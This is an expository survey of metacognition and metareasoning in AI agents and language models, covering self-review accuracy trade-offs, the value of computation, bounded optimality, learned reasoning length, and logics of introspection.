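Cox (2005), in *Perpetual Self-Aware Cognitive Agents*, connected Meta-AQUA to a planner to make an agent called INTRO, which could act on its explanations. INTRO moves along a corridor of four squares containing a wumpus, a creature from a standard textbook exercise. It hears the wumpus scream, explains the scream as hunger, and plans to feed the wumpus. A surprising event can also mean that the agent's beliefs need changing, but INTRO could not decide whether to change its beliefs or the world, because Cox had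 programmed it always to try to change the world. The demonstration shows how an agent can generate a goal from a surprise, but it gives little evidence of how accurate the agent's explanations would be in a larger world.

Cox and colleagues later built an agent whose meta level reads a trace of its mental states and sometimes attributes failures to gaps in its knowledge. In their experiment, the agent looks after a garden, where it must kill invasive plants with herbicide and preserve native ones. Its initial description of spraying omits the fact that the herbicide also kills plants in neighbouring squares. When a native plant dies and the agent fails to explain the death, the meta level treats the missing explanation as a failure of reasoning, just as it would a missing plan. The meta level then finds a stored pattern that attributes such failures to incomplete knowledge of an action,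 sets a goal to learn more about spraying, and runs a learning algorithm on examples of what happened. The algorithm corrects the description of spraying, and the agent can then reject goals that would do more harm than good.

The experiment compared the learning agent with an ordinary planning agent on problems with between 1 and 20 goals, using 100 random gardens for each number of goals. With three native plants for every invasive one, the learning agent achieved a clearly larger share of its goals than the ordinary agent. The advantage was smaller at a ratio of 60 to 40, where invasive plants were next to native ones less often and the ordinary agent's ignorance did less harm.

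The ordinary agent couldn't learn, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of metacognition from the benefit of learning. A simpler program that revised its description of the spray whenever a plant unexpectedly died might have done equally well. Cox and colleagues consider this comparison problematic because they regard deliberate learning towards a goal as already metacognitive. But that is partly a matter of definition, and a designer would still want to know whether the simpler program was enough.

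### When a check repairs more than it spoils

For a system that answers questions, a simple calculation shows when checking will improve accuracy. Suppose the system answers a share a of its questions correctly and then reviews every answer. The review repairs a share r of the wrong answers and spoils a share c of the right ones. Accuracy after the review is

a(1 − c) + (1 − a)r

so the review helps only if

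(1 − a)r > ac

Suppose the system gets 70% of its answers right, and checking them corrects 30% of the wrong ones. On 100 questions, it corrects 9 of its 30 wrong answers. If it also changes 5% of its 70 right answers to wrong ones, it loses 3.5, and accuracy rises to 75.5%. If it changes 20%, it loses 14, and accuracy falls to 65%. Accuracy stays at 70% if it changes about 13%.

A review raises accuracy only if a < r/(r + c), where a is the system's starting accuracy, r is the share of wrong answers the review repairs, and c is the share of right answers it spoils. A review that repairs 30% of wrong answers and spoils 20% of right ones helps only a system that starts below 60%. It would raise a system's accuracy from 50% to 55%, but lower it from 70% to 65%. A more accurate system needs a more careful review, because it has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to repair. At 90%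 accuracy, a review that repairs 30% of wrong answers lowers accuracy if it spoils more than one in 30 right answers.

Both rates depend on how well the reviewer spots errors and how well it revises the answers it flags. Suppose it flags 60% of wrong answers and corrects half of those, which gives the repair rate of 30%. If it also flags 10% of right answers and makes half of those wrong, it spoils 5%. A designer could improve this reviewer by making it better at spotting or fixing errors, or by having it leave a flagged answer alone when it has no better one. The simple loop in the grid experiment did not leave flagged answers alone in this way.

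### Asking a language model to look again

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and colleagues (2023) had language models review their own answers to reasoning problems. Without outside feedback, the models struggled to correct their reasoning, and their accuracy sometimes fell. Huang and colleagues also criticized earlier, more favourable experiments for using the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising.

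This criticism matters because stopping the model at every right answer reduces c to zero. In the 70% example, a review with a repair rate of 30% would then raise accuracy to 79%, even if the model couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. On yes-or-no questions, accuracy would reach 100%, since a model told that its answer is wrong only has to switch. Such an experiment measures how well a model uses a correct verdict, which it won't have when it answers a new question by itself.

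A model can sometimes correct its answer by reviewing it without new information. Checking a solution can be much easier than finding one, as when someone substitutes a proposed value into an equation. The model may also derive a consequence of its beliefs that it had missed. But if it got the answer wrong because of a mistaken belief, it will probably rely on that belief again when it reviews the answer. It may also take a request to look again as a sign that something is wrong, and abandon a right answer.

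Since Huang and colleagues' 2023 result, developers have trained models to reason at length before answering, and such a model can check and revise its work along the way. A review of the finished answer then has to find errors that those checks missed. If the model is right 95% of the time and the review corrects 10% of the remaining errors, the review lowers overall accuracy if it changes more than about one in 190 right answers to wrong ones. A model could therefore benefit from checking its work during reasoning and still lose accuracy from a review afterwards.

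To measure how much checking during reasoning helps, researchers would have to compare models that use similar amounts of computation but differ in whether they check. Otherwise a model that reasons for longer might do better because it explores more solutions, and the checks might contribute little. The number of times a model writes that it should verify something is poor evidence of whether checking helps, because the model may then verify nothing or approve an error.

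Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, cite a related problem that Song and colleagues (2024) identified and called the generation-verification gap. A model that learns from its own judgments of its work gains less as its ability to solve tasks outpaces its ability to evaluate the solutions. In terms of the condition above, *a* has risen while *r* and *c* have stayed much the same. Liu and van der Schaar argue that agents should therefore be able to assess and adapt how they learn, instead of relying on a procedure fixed by designers. Fixed procedures do have this weakness, but an agent that chooses its own procedure also has to evaluate that choice, and may do so no better than it evaluates its answers.

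### Checking against something new

Besides rereading its answer, a model can check it by running a program it has written, using a calculator, or looking up a source. If a program gives the wrong output for an input whose correct output is known, the program contains an error, even if the model believed it was correct. A correct test never rejects a correct program, so a model that revises only after a failed test should rarely replace a right answer with a wrong one. It can still miss errors, because a program can pass every test and fail on another input.

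Other kinds of evidence are less reliable. A model that looks up a date may find an outdated page and replace a right answer with a wrong one. If a model writes its own tests for a program, they may contain the same misunderstanding as the program.

The robot in *Crossing Boundaries* shows how a second source of evidence can help. It had to drive down a corridor and find the research lab's door, which had a blue sign. One vision program found blue signs quickly but could not tell them apart, so a robot using it alone stopped at the first door, which was the wrong one. Another program compared detailed features of the sign, but it processed images so slowly that the robot drove past the right door without recognizing it.

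A third version of the robot used the less demanding program until it found a possible match, then paused and ran the more demanding one. It correctly rejected the signs on the first two doors. It had more information than a robot that merely reconsidered its first judgment, because the second program examined different features and the pause gave it time to see the whole sign. The experiment used only one corridor and one speed. A slower robot could have used the more demanding program throughout, but it would have taken longer to travel and used its processor more heavily.

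Language models can also learn from outside checks during training. In a 2022 method called STaR, trainers have a model try problems with known answers, then train it further on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Liu and van der Schaar point out that this model does not assess its own abilities or progress. The check comes from the answer key, so the method is hard to extend to tasks without one. It can also reward bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

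Voyager, an agent that uses a language model to play Minecraft, tracks the skills it has, considers which new tasks it could learn, and measures its progress partly by the items it has crafted. Liu and van der Schaar report that it outperformed versions whose learning was guided from outside, including one that followed a curriculum designed by experts. This is evidence that self-assessment can help an agent choose what to learn. It is weaker evidence about reviewing answers, because Voyager can see in the game whether it has made an item, while a model rereading a proof gets no such feedback.

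### Confidence and what to recheck

A system that can estimate how likely each of its answers is to be right can review only the doubtful ones. These estimates are well calibrated if they match how often the system is right, so that, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Developers can measure calibration by grouping answers by stated confidence and counting how many in each group are right.

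A system's confidence can show which answers need checking only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Good calibration alone doesn't ensure this. A system that is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated overall, but its confidence gives no clue which answers are wrong.

The review that repairs 30% of wrong answers and spoils 20% of right ones lowers accuracy from 70% to 65% if the system reviews all 100 of its answers. But suppose the system is confident about 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and unsure about the other 50, of which 25 are right. If it reviews only the unsure ones, it repairs 7.5 and spoils 5, so overall accuracy rises to 72.5%. The review helps here because the unsure group starts at 50% accuracy, below the break-even point of 60%.

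If the system's confidence were no better than chance, each group would contain about 35 right answers, and reviewing one group would lower accuracy to 67.5%. The calculation also assumes the review works equally well on both groups. A system may be more likely to abandon a right answer when it is unsure, so developers need to measure r and c on the answers it would review.

Research on people suggests that accurate self-assessment may help. Anderson and colleagues cite studies of students preparing for tests, in which those who judged the difficulty of the material more accurately also tended to do better academically. This correlation doesn't show that accurate judgments improve results, since knowing the subject well could improve both.

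A language model's stated confidence can predict whether its answer is right without describing anything inside the model. For instance, a model might have learned that answers about obscure dates are often wrong, and so state low confidence on every question about them. This rule would help it decide what to look up, but an outside observer could use the same rule. The rule would also miss the model's errors about famous dates.

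## When is self-monitoring worth its cost?

A system that reviews 50 doubtful answers instead of all 100 halves the time and computing power it uses for review. But even a review that improves accuracy may not be worth doing, for instance when the user needs an answer immediately. A designer can treat a check on the system's own reasoning as a computation and weigh its benefit against the resources it needs.

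### The value of a computation

In 1991, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined the value of a computation by comparing what an agent would do after it with what the agent would do now:

value of computation = expected value of the action chosen afterwards − expected value of the action chosen now − cost of the time

Suppose a reasoner has to choose between action A, which is worth 10, and action B, which is equally likely to be worth 14 or 4. B averages 9, so the reasoner would choose A. Before acting, it can check its reasoning about B. A perfect check would reveal what B is worth. Half the time the reasoner would switch to B and get 14, and half the time it would stay with A and get 10. The average is 12, compared with 10 without the check, so the check is worth at most 2.

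Now suppose the check is right only 80% of the time. After a favourable result, B is worth 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 4 = 12 on average, and the reasoner chooses it. After an unfavourable result, B is worth 6, and the reasoner chooses A. The two results are equally likely, so the reasoner's choice is worth 11 on average, and the check is worth up to 1.

At 60% reliability, the check is worth nothing. A favourable result raises B's expected value only to 10, the same as A's, so the reasoner never has a reason to switch. The check still makes the reasoner's beliefs about B more accurate, but greater accuracy is useful here only if it could change the choice.

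The calculation also depends on the reasoner knowing how reliable its check is. If it believes the check is 80% reliable when it is no better than a coin toss, it will switch to B half the time and average only 9 when it does. Its overall average falls to 9.5, even before subtracting the resources the check used.

### Checks that pay only in combination

A simple way for a reasoner to decide whether to run a check is to assume that it will act immediately afterwards. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, call this the myopic policy. A reasoner that follows it tends to stop computing too early, because changing its mind often takes more than one computation.

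Suppose the reasoner has two checks on B, each 60% reliable and costing 0.1, whose errors are independent. Neither check is worth anything alone, so the myopic policy runs neither. But two favourable results raise the chance that B is worth 14 to about 69%, and B's expected value to about 10.9. The reasoner can run one check, and run the other only if the first result is favourable. This plan gains 0.24 on average and costs 0.15, so it is worth following. If the second check always made the same errors as the first, the plan would gain nothing.

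Hay and his co-authors prove that the myopic policy never computes when the best possible policy would stop. It may stop too early, but stopping is sure to be best if the myopic policy would also stop in every state that further computation could lead to. The example doesn't meet this condition, because after one favourable result the other check is worth 0.48 before subtracting its cost.

Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* gives an example in which the best first test depends on how many tests there is time for. A robot has reached a gap in the floor that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Descending a staircase is worth 2, jumping a hole is worth 1, and walking away is worth 0. A wrong guess destroys the robot, so it should descend or jump only if it is certain what the gap is.

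If the robot has time for only one test, it should check whether it is inside a building, because being inside one would prove that the gap is a staircase. Dropping an object and listening for it to land can't identify the gap by itself, because hearing it land would leave a staircase or a hole possible, and silence would leave a hole or a canyon. But if the robot has time for two tests, it should drop the object first, because the result shows which test to run next. This raises the expected value from 1/3 to 5/12.

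A reasoner that considers combinations of checks also needs to know when to stop checking. Hay and colleagues show that the best policy runs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the example with A and B, perfect information is worth 2, so if each check costs 0.1, the best policy runs at most 20 checks on average.

In a particular case, even the best policy may deliberate for longer than the decision is worth. Suppose one action succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time. The reasoner can simulate the second action to find out which, but each failure cancels the evidence from one success. After equal numbers of both, the reasoner is as uncertain as when it started, so another simulation is worth as much as the first, however many it has already run.

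Hay and his co-authors also tested a compromise called the blinkered policy, which considers any number of further computations, but only about one action at a time. On simulated problems with 25 actions, it clearly outperformed the myopic policy and the other methods they tried. For the board game Go, they used a related method that stopped simulating when more simulations seemed unlikely to change the move, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. On a small board, with 10,000 simulations per move and the best of several stopping thresholds, this method won 64% of its games against a standard search method. Its advantage was smaller with many more or many fewer simulations.

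### Deciding whether to decide

Calculating the value of a check takes time too. If the reasoner spends 2 units' worth of time working out that a check is worth 1 unit, it would have done better to act at once. It could first consider whether the calculation is worthwhile, but this also takes time, and the same problem repeats at every further level.

*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) shows how this regress arises for a planning agent, such as a Mars rover deciding what to do before a sandstorm arrives. The choice between thinking and acting can itself be written as a planning problem, and Lin proves that solving it takes at most polynomially longer than running the original planner. But setting up the new problem may require running the original planner to the end, in which case the rover would finish its plan before working out whether planning was worthwhile. It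 would also have to divide its time between planning and deciding whether to plan, which is another problem of the same kind.

The simplest way to stop the regress is to put a fixed rule that needs little computation at the top and never deliberate about it. Like the myopic policy, Lin's algorithms calculate at each step as if the agent won't think again, but they repeat the calculation at the next step, so the agent can keep thinking.

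A rule that takes even less computation is to check whenever the average values of the two best actions are within 2 of each other. This rule runs the check in the original example, where A is worth 10 and B averages 9, but it would also run the check if B were certainly worth 9, when there is nothing to learn. It would skip the check if B were equally likely to be worth 20 or −10, although a perfect check would then be worth 5. A reasoner that never examines its top rule won't discover such mistakes, so the designer has to look for them.

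Another solution is to learn the rule in advance. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018) use the fact that the benefit of a computation, before subtracting its cost, usually lies between the benefit of acting immediately afterwards and the benefit of perfect information. For the 80% reliable check on B, these are 1 and 2. Their method learns from practice how to combine such quantities into an estimate of the computation's benefit, so the agent doesn't have to consider every possible sequence of later computations.

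Callaway and colleagues tested the method on deciding when to stop computing, dividing computation between options, and planning. It performed close to optimally on all three, and in a simulated emergency it was still useful after they counted the time spent on metareasoning. Learning in advance spreads the computation used for training over many decisions, though someone still has to decide once how long to train. If training uses computation worth 1,000 units of value and saves 0.1 units per decision, the savings equal what training used after 10,000 decisions.

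### Lipman's fixed point

The economist Barton Lipman asked whether the regress of deciding how to decide makes the idea of a limited but rational agent incoherent. If an agent is too limited to choose the best action, it seems odd to assume that it can choose the best way of deciding.

In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) imagines an agent choosing between $100 and a prize that is worth $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. The agent can read the number, so in a sense it has all the information it needs, but it doesn't know what the prize is worth. It could try to compute the answer, but it may not know how long that would take or whether its calculator can do it. It could buy a book of algorithms, but it may not know whether the book would help.

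Lipman builds a model of this agent in stages. He starts with its possible actions and adds its uncertainty about them. He then adds every procedure it could use to reduce that uncertainty, then its uncertainty about those procedures, and so on. The model is complete if it reaches a fixed point, where adding the ways to reduce the remaining uncertainty leaves the set of options unchanged.

Finitely many stages are generally not enough, and neither is an ordinary infinite sequence of them. At each stage the agent can investigate only the uncertainty from earlier stages, so a procedure in which it asks one question about every stage in turn doesn't belong to any of them. Lipman therefore continues the construction into transfinite stages, which come after the whole ordinary sequence. He proves that the construction always reaches a fixed point if there is some limit, possibly a very large infinite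 one, on how many aspects of its uncertainty the agent can investigate in one computation.

At the fixed point, the agent can choose the option that seems best to it, because every way of thinking further is already among its options. Only the modeller has to go through the infinite stages. This answers the charge of incoherence but is little help to an engineer, because the proof doesn't show how to construct the fixed point, and the option that seems best may still be bad. Lipman also notes that no procedure in the model can resolve the uncertainty about itself.

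### Judging the whole program

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by changing what the designer tries to optimize. A perfectly rational agent would always choose the best action, but no real machine can do this in a complicated environment, because finding the best action takes time. Choosing the best sequence of computations for each decision has the same problem, since finding that sequence also takes time and is often harder than the original decision. Russell and Subramanian instead propose looking for the best program for a particular machine and environment, and an agent that runs such a program is bounded-optimal.

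For example, an ordinary computer can't always play the best chess move within the time limit. But a machine with 8 megabytes of program memory can run only a finite number of programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected score under tournament conditions. That score already reflects the time the program spends checking its moves or deciding whether to check them, so the time spent on metareasoning doesn't need to be counted separately.

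Russell and Subramanian work out the best program for some simple cases, using a mail-sorting machine as their example. Their programs run a fixed list of decision procedures, each with a known running time and expected quality, and act on the best result so far. For example, one procedure might take 2 seconds and have an expected quality of 0.3, while another takes 5 seconds and has an expected quality of 0.5.

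If each second of delay lowers an answer's value by 0.05, the quick procedure is worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 and the slow one 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. The best program runs only the slow procedure, because running the quick one first would waste two seconds. Now suppose instead that delay doesn't matter until a deadline, which is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The slow procedure alone then has an expected value of 0.25, because it has a 50% chance of finishing before the deadline. Running the quick one first raises the expected value to 0.30, because the machine will often have an answer when it would otherwise have none.

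Russell and Subramanian prove that with a fixed cost of time, the best program of this type is always a single procedure. This doesn't show that checking is wasteful in general, because their programs can't choose the next step based on the last result, and that ability made the pair of 60%-reliable checks worthwhile.

Under bounded optimality, designers should include self-monitoring if the best program with it does better than the best program without it. This standard is clear, but it includes no method for finding either program. The search also takes time, so designers may have to settle for a program that is merely good. They can at least do the search before the agent faces its deadline.

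### How hard it is to allocate thinking time

Conitzer and Sandholm studied how hard it is to find the best way to divide limited thinking time. In one of their examples, a newspaper company has a few hours of computing time to improve its delivery routes in three cities. With five hours, it does best to split the time between two cities, for a saving of 2.5, but with six hours it should spend all the time on the third city, for a saving of 4.

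They prove this kind of problem is NP-complete, even if the company can predict exactly how much each hour will save. No known method solves every NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt one exists. Choosing which of several actions to evaluate next is at least as hard. Choosing tests to identify an unknown situation, as the robot at the gap must, is PSPACE-hard in general, which computer scientists believe is harder still.

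Dividing time is much easier if each extra hour on a problem always brings a smaller gain than the one before. The company could then give each hour to whichever city would gain most from it. Dividing time is harder when some computations produce nothing until they have run for a while, and the myopic policy fails for much the same reason.

These results concern the hardest cases, and Conitzer and Sandholm don't present them as an argument against metareasoning. Hay and his co-authors found an easier case, in which a reasoner chooses between an action with a known chance of success and one whose chance is completely unknown. If success is worth 1 and each simulation subtracts 0.01, the best policy runs at most 22 simulations, and a computer can calculate it exactly. Lin's result is also compatible with the hardness results, because it compares metareasoning with a planner that may itself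 take a very long time.

### Language models that learn how long to think

Language models trained to reason before answering repeatedly face the same choice between continuing and stopping. They typically stop by generating a marker that ends the reasoning. Replacing this marker with the word "Wait" makes a model continue and can improve its accuracy. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that a marker trained for this purpose improved performance more than "Wait" did.

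Models can also reason for far too long. *Just Enough Thinking* (2025) cites DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which generated over 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in answer to "What is 2 + 3?" They kept repeating the same steps, probably because training had taught them to keep checking their answers. Almost all of this checking was worthless by Russell and Wefald's definition, since it had no realistic chance of changing the answer.

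A common remedy is to penalize long answers during training. A uniform penalty can discourage reasoning on problems that need it, so the method in *Just Enough Thinking* adapts the penalty to the difficulty of the problem. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes another method, AnytimeReasoner, which trains a model under varying token budgets and rewards correct answers from reasoning that has been cut short. As with the mail sorter's uncertain deadline, it helps to have a usable answer early.

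Other methods teach a model to decide how much to reason before it starts. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a small model to choose between no reasoning, short reasoning and long reasoning with the first token of its response. The average response fell from 4,796 tokens to 2,811. Running the learned policy takes almost no extra compute, so this method largely avoids the regress, but the model has to choose before it has seen how the problem develops.

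The model was more accurate when it chose the brief modes than when it chose long reasoning. Kassenaar and his co-authors take this as evidence that it was sorting problems by difficulty rather than choosing at random. That seems right, but the difference in accuracy doesn't show that the model chose the best mode for each problem. To test that, researchers would have to run each problem in all three modes.

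Difficulty may also be a poor guide to how long a model should think. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the length of reasoning mainly affects accuracy on questions that a model can partly solve. We would expect this from the value of computation, since more thinking can't improve an answer that is already reliably right and is wasted on a question that the model will get wrong anyway. The paper's training method compares several responses to each question to estimate whether longer or shorter reasoning helps. It improved first-attempt accuracy by up to 4% and shortened the reasoning by 37%.

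Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, train a model to decide whether to reason and for how long. They use records of how often a reference model succeeded on each problem and how many tokens it needed. They give a bonus for brevity only when the answer is correct, so the model can't earn it by giving up quickly. But like STaR, the method depends on an answer key.

A learned policy also reflects how heavily training penalized extra time. One user may want a quick answer, while a mathematician running the model overnight may accept thousands of extra tokens. If the model can't tell which user it has, it will check too much for the first or too little for the second. Some methods therefore let users state a target length in the prompt, so that part of the decision rests with the person who knows how long they can wait.

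## Can a reasoner be wrong about its own beliefs?

A system that decides when to check its reasoning relies on beliefs about itself. For example, it may believe that it doesn't know where the striped block is, or that its check is right 80% of the time. A consistent reasoner with both positive and negative introspection is never wrong about what it believes. Logicians usually describe such a reasoner with the logic KD45, which also assumes that the reasoner believes every consequence of its beliefs. But an engineer building a machine can't simply assume that it will have perfect knowledge of its own beliefs.

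### The beliefs of an ideal agent

Moore (1985), in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, asked what a rational reasoner should believe if it starts from a given set of premises. He called his answer autoepistemic logic and illustrated it with his belief that he had no older brother. He believed that he would know if he had one, and since he knew of none, he concluded that he had none, rather than relying on his parents having told him so.

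Let A be the agent's premises and T the set of everything it believes. Moore's logic requires that

T = the logical consequences of A, plus Bφ for every φ in T, plus ¬Bφ for every φ not in T

T appears on both sides of the equation, so the agent can't calculate T directly from A. It has to guess a set and check that the equation returns the same set, which would make that set a fixed point.

In the example, let o be "I have an older brother". The only premise is o → Bo. Suppose o is not in T. The equation then adds ¬Bo, which together with the premise implies ¬o. Nothing implies o, so this guess was correct. Suppose instead that o is in T. The equation then adds Bo, but o doesn't follow from Bo and the premise, so this guess fails. The only solution therefore contains both ¬Bo and ¬o.

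If Moore's mother told him he had a brother, that statement (o) would become a premise, and its negation (¬o) would disappear from his set of beliefs, T. In ordinary logic, a new premise never removes an old conclusion. Moore explains the difference by comparing ¬Bo ("I do not believe o") to "I am hungry", which can be true for one speaker and false for another. The truth of ¬Bo depends on the set of beliefs it belongs to, and the new premise changes that set.

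The conclusion can still be false, because the premise may be false. Moore's parents might have given up a son for adoption before Moore was born and never mentioned it. Moore would then be right that he did not believe he had an older brother, but wrong to conclude that he had none.

Moore also proved that two ideal agents with the same beliefs about the world have the same beliefs about themselves. Real systems that agree about the world can still differ in their beliefs about themselves, for example when only one of two otherwise identical blocks robots has searched its store for the striped block.

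### Assuming only ignorance

An agent with perfect introspection can still lack good reasons for its beliefs. Suppose a robot's only information is that the striped block is either on the white block or on the floor. It could believe that the striped block is on the white one, believe that it believes this, and be right about what it believes, yet have no basis for its belief about the block's position. Moore's equation rules this out because the position doesn't follow from the robot's information and its beliefs about its own beliefs.

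The equation still lets an agent assume that it believes φ while deriving φ, so some beliefs can support themselves. Kurt Konolige's 1992 paper on ideal introspection removes this possibility by letting the agent make assumptions only about what it does not believe. The agent must derive everything else from its premises and these assumptions, using ordinary logic and a rule for inferring Bφ from φ. Konolige proves that no smaller set of beliefs about the world would let the agent keep its premises and have perfect introspection.

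The agent needs to make assumptions about its ignorance. According to Konolige, a rule for concluding ¬Bφ would have to take account of every possible derivation of φ, including those that use the rule's own conclusion. The agent therefore assumes ¬Bφ at the start and checks at the end that it hasn't derived φ.

Sometimes no set of beliefs passes the check. In one of Konolige's examples, an agent believes that the copier is broken. It also believes that if it doesn't believe the repairman has arrived, the copier is fine. It can infer that it believes the repairman has arrived, but it has no grounds for believing that he has. The agent could avoid this problem by adding the premise that if it believes he has arrived, then he has. Konolige treats this premise as a claim about how reliable the agent's beliefs are, not as a law of logic, because an agent can believe something false.

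A working program would keep running even when the equation had no solution. It might store "I believe that the repairman has arrived" without storing "The repairman has arrived", and so be wrong about its own beliefs. The mistake would come from an inference about a copier, not from a fault in how the program searches its store.

Moore also summarizes a less demanding logic by David Israel, which aims to prevent false introspective beliefs without requiring complete ones. Its main axiom is

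Bφ → ¬B¬Bφ

If the reasoner believes φ, it does not believe that it lacks this belief, though it may have no view about whether it believes φ. Israel motivates this axiom by the oddness of saying "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining", a puzzle named after the philosopher G. E. Moore. The axiom alone doesn't rule out the copier program's mistake of believing that it believes φ when it doesn't.

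### Why no program can confirm everything it doesn't believe

To confirm that φ is not one of its implicit beliefs, a robot has to confirm that φ does not follow from its store. Moore's system uses propositional logic, in which a computer can do this for a finite set of premises by trying every combination of true and false. This may be slow, but it always finishes.

First-order logic adds expressions such as "every block" and "some block". In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no program can always determine whether a first-order sentence follows from others. A systematic search will eventually find a proof if the sentence follows, but it may continue forever if the sentence doesn't.

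A reasoner with unlimited time could confirm each of its implicit beliefs by searching for proofs, but there would be cases of non-belief that it could never confirm. If some procedure could confirm every case in which φ doesn't follow, a robot could run it alongside the search for proofs, and one of the two would always finish. The robot would then always find out whether φ follows, which Church and Turing proved impossible.

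It can be easy for a reasoner to show that its beliefs don't settle a particular question. The blocks robot can show that its three sentences don't settle where the striped block is by describing two arrangements that fit them all, one with the block on the floor and one with it on the white block. But a general-purpose reasoner can't count on finding such a demonstration.

*Towards Realistic Autocognitive Inference* (Morbini and Schubert, 2006) uses the question "Do pigs have wings?" to illustrate how far several logical methods are from ordinary thinking. People answer at once, but these methods would answer by verifying that the system's knowledge doesn't imply that pigs have wings, which can be arbitrarily difficult or even impossible.

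### Knowing as quick retrieval

Lenhart Schubert's solution, in *Some Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Requirements for Self-Awareness* (2005), is to change what counts as knowing. The system he describes adds sentences to its store with an operation called TELL and queries the store with one called ASK, which may make some inferences but must always finish. To find out whether it knows φ, the system runs ASK on φ. It concludes that it knows φ if the answer is yes and that it doesn't if the answer is no. The procedure doesn't test whether φ is true, so it works equally well for belief.

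Schubert imagines a robot that knows that cats don't have wings, although it has never considered the matter. It doesn't immediately know whether 76,543 is prime, but it does after thinking about it. Morbini and Schubert say that most educated people know that Egypt is nearer the equator than Finland, but would have to work out that 28 is the sum of its proper divisors. Nobody knows whether the first player in chess can force a win, although the answer follows from the rules. Implicit belief includes everything that follows from what a person believes, so everyone who knows the rules of chess already implicitly believes the answer.

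Morbini and Schubert suggest that ASK needn't have a fixed time limit. It could instead use only kinds of inference that finish quickly, with more time allowed for longer sentences. When their program EPILOG queries itself about "φ and ψ", it puts as much effort into each part as it would into a separate question. With one fixed limit for the whole question, a system could know φ and know ψ but run out of time before confirming that it knew both.

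A system that uses this method is right about what it knows when it runs ASK, because knowing φ means that ASK would return yes. As with KD45, the accuracy comes from a definition, but a computer can satisfy this one. The system can still be wrong later if it stores the result. If the robot stores a sentence saying that it doesn't know whether 76,543 is prime, and then works out that it is, the stored sentence is out of date. The robot can avoid this error by recording when each such sentence was true, or by running ASK again whenever it needs to know.

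ASK can also mistake an assumption for a belief. To prove a sentence of the form "if φ, then ψ", a reasoner often assumes φ temporarily and tries to derive ψ. Suppose EPILOG used this method to prove "If pigs have wings, then I know that they do". It would add "pigs have wings" to its store, find the sentence there when it queried the store, and conclude that it knew pigs have wings. Morbini and Schubert point out that this would be unsound. EPILOG has to query only what it knew before making the assumption.

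Since a negative answer from ASK only means that φ wasn't quickly available, the system needs further premises before it can conclude that φ is false. EPILOG's premises include that it is familiar with pigs, that wings are a major body part, and that it knows every major body part of any natural kind it is familiar with. It runs ASK on whether pigs have wings, gets a negative answer, and concludes that they don't. It couldn't use these premises to deny that pigs have an appendix, because an appendix isn't a major body part. It also couldn't use them to deny that thrips, a kind of insect, have wings if it knew little about thrips.

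EPILOG uses a similar argument to conclude that a phone didn't ring. It was awake and within earshot with normal hearing, and it would have known if it had heard the phone, but it has no such knowledge. Moore's premise about his brother is less specific. Asking *how* he would have known might have led him to consider an adoption before he was born.

### An inner scanner that can fail

Philosophers disagree about how people know their own beliefs, and their accounts also describe ways to build a machine that knows its own. In 1968, David Armstrong argued that introspection is one part of the brain scanning another. The scanner is separate from the state it scans, so a faulty scanner could report a belief that isn't there or miss one that is.

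In *Reading One's Own Mind*, Nichols and Stich propose a simple mechanism for detecting beliefs. It copies a representation from a person's store of beliefs, inserts the copy into "I believe that ___", and puts the result back in the store. They argue that this requires no theory of how minds work and would be trivial to implement.

A programmer who implemented this copying would have to decide what happens when the original belief changes. If the robot stops believing that the dotted block is on the black one, its store may still contain "I believe that the dotted block is on the black one". Doyle's system of reasons could prevent this by withdrawing the copy along with the original. But the robot can't learn by copying that it knows nothing about the striped block, because there is no belief to copy. It would still need to search its beliefs to find that out.

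Sydney Shoemaker argued that self-knowledge does not depend on an inner scanner that detects one's beliefs. If it did, a perfectly rational person could lack the scanner and have to learn their own beliefs from their behavior, as other people would. But such a person would realize that it is odd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe it", and that if it is raining, they should answer yes when asked whether they believe it is. They would end up speaking and acting like someone with ordinary self-knowledge, so Shoemaker saw no reason to deny that they had it. In his view, if a rational person has the concept of belief, then believing that they believe φ is part of believing φ.

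An engineer could build a machine to fit either account. A robot's beliefs and reports should agree if it uses the same lookup to act on a belief and to report it, but they may disagree if it keeps a separate table of what it believes. Armstrong would explain a disagreement as a failure of the scanner. Shoemaker would have to treat it as a failure of the robot's rationality, which seems odd when the only fault is that one table didn't update.

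### Looking at the world

Gareth Evans noticed in 1982 that people often answer questions about their beliefs without looking inward. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the same facts you would consider if they asked whether there will be one. Alex Byrne later turned this into a rule: if φ, believe that you believe φ.

When a reasoner infers Bφ (that it believes φ) from φ, the resulting belief is true even if φ is false. The reasoner can apply this rule only when it takes φ to be true, and taking φ to be true is believing it. The rule does look poor as an inference from evidence, since the fact that a coin is under the sofa is no evidence that anyone believes it is there.

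Schubert's ASK works in much the same way as Byrne's rule, because it answers whether the system knows φ by asking about φ itself. Byrne's rule therefore also risks mistaking an assumption for a belief. If a machine applies the rule to something it has only assumed for a proof, it may form a false belief about itself.

A machine that answers questions about its beliefs by looking at the world reports what it believes after considering the question, which may not be what it believed before. Suppose an engineer wants to know why a robot took a certain route this morning, so she asks whether it believed then that the tunnel was open. If the robot looks at the tunnel now and sees a barrier, it learns nothing about what it believed this morning. To answer her, it needs a record of what it believed at the time.

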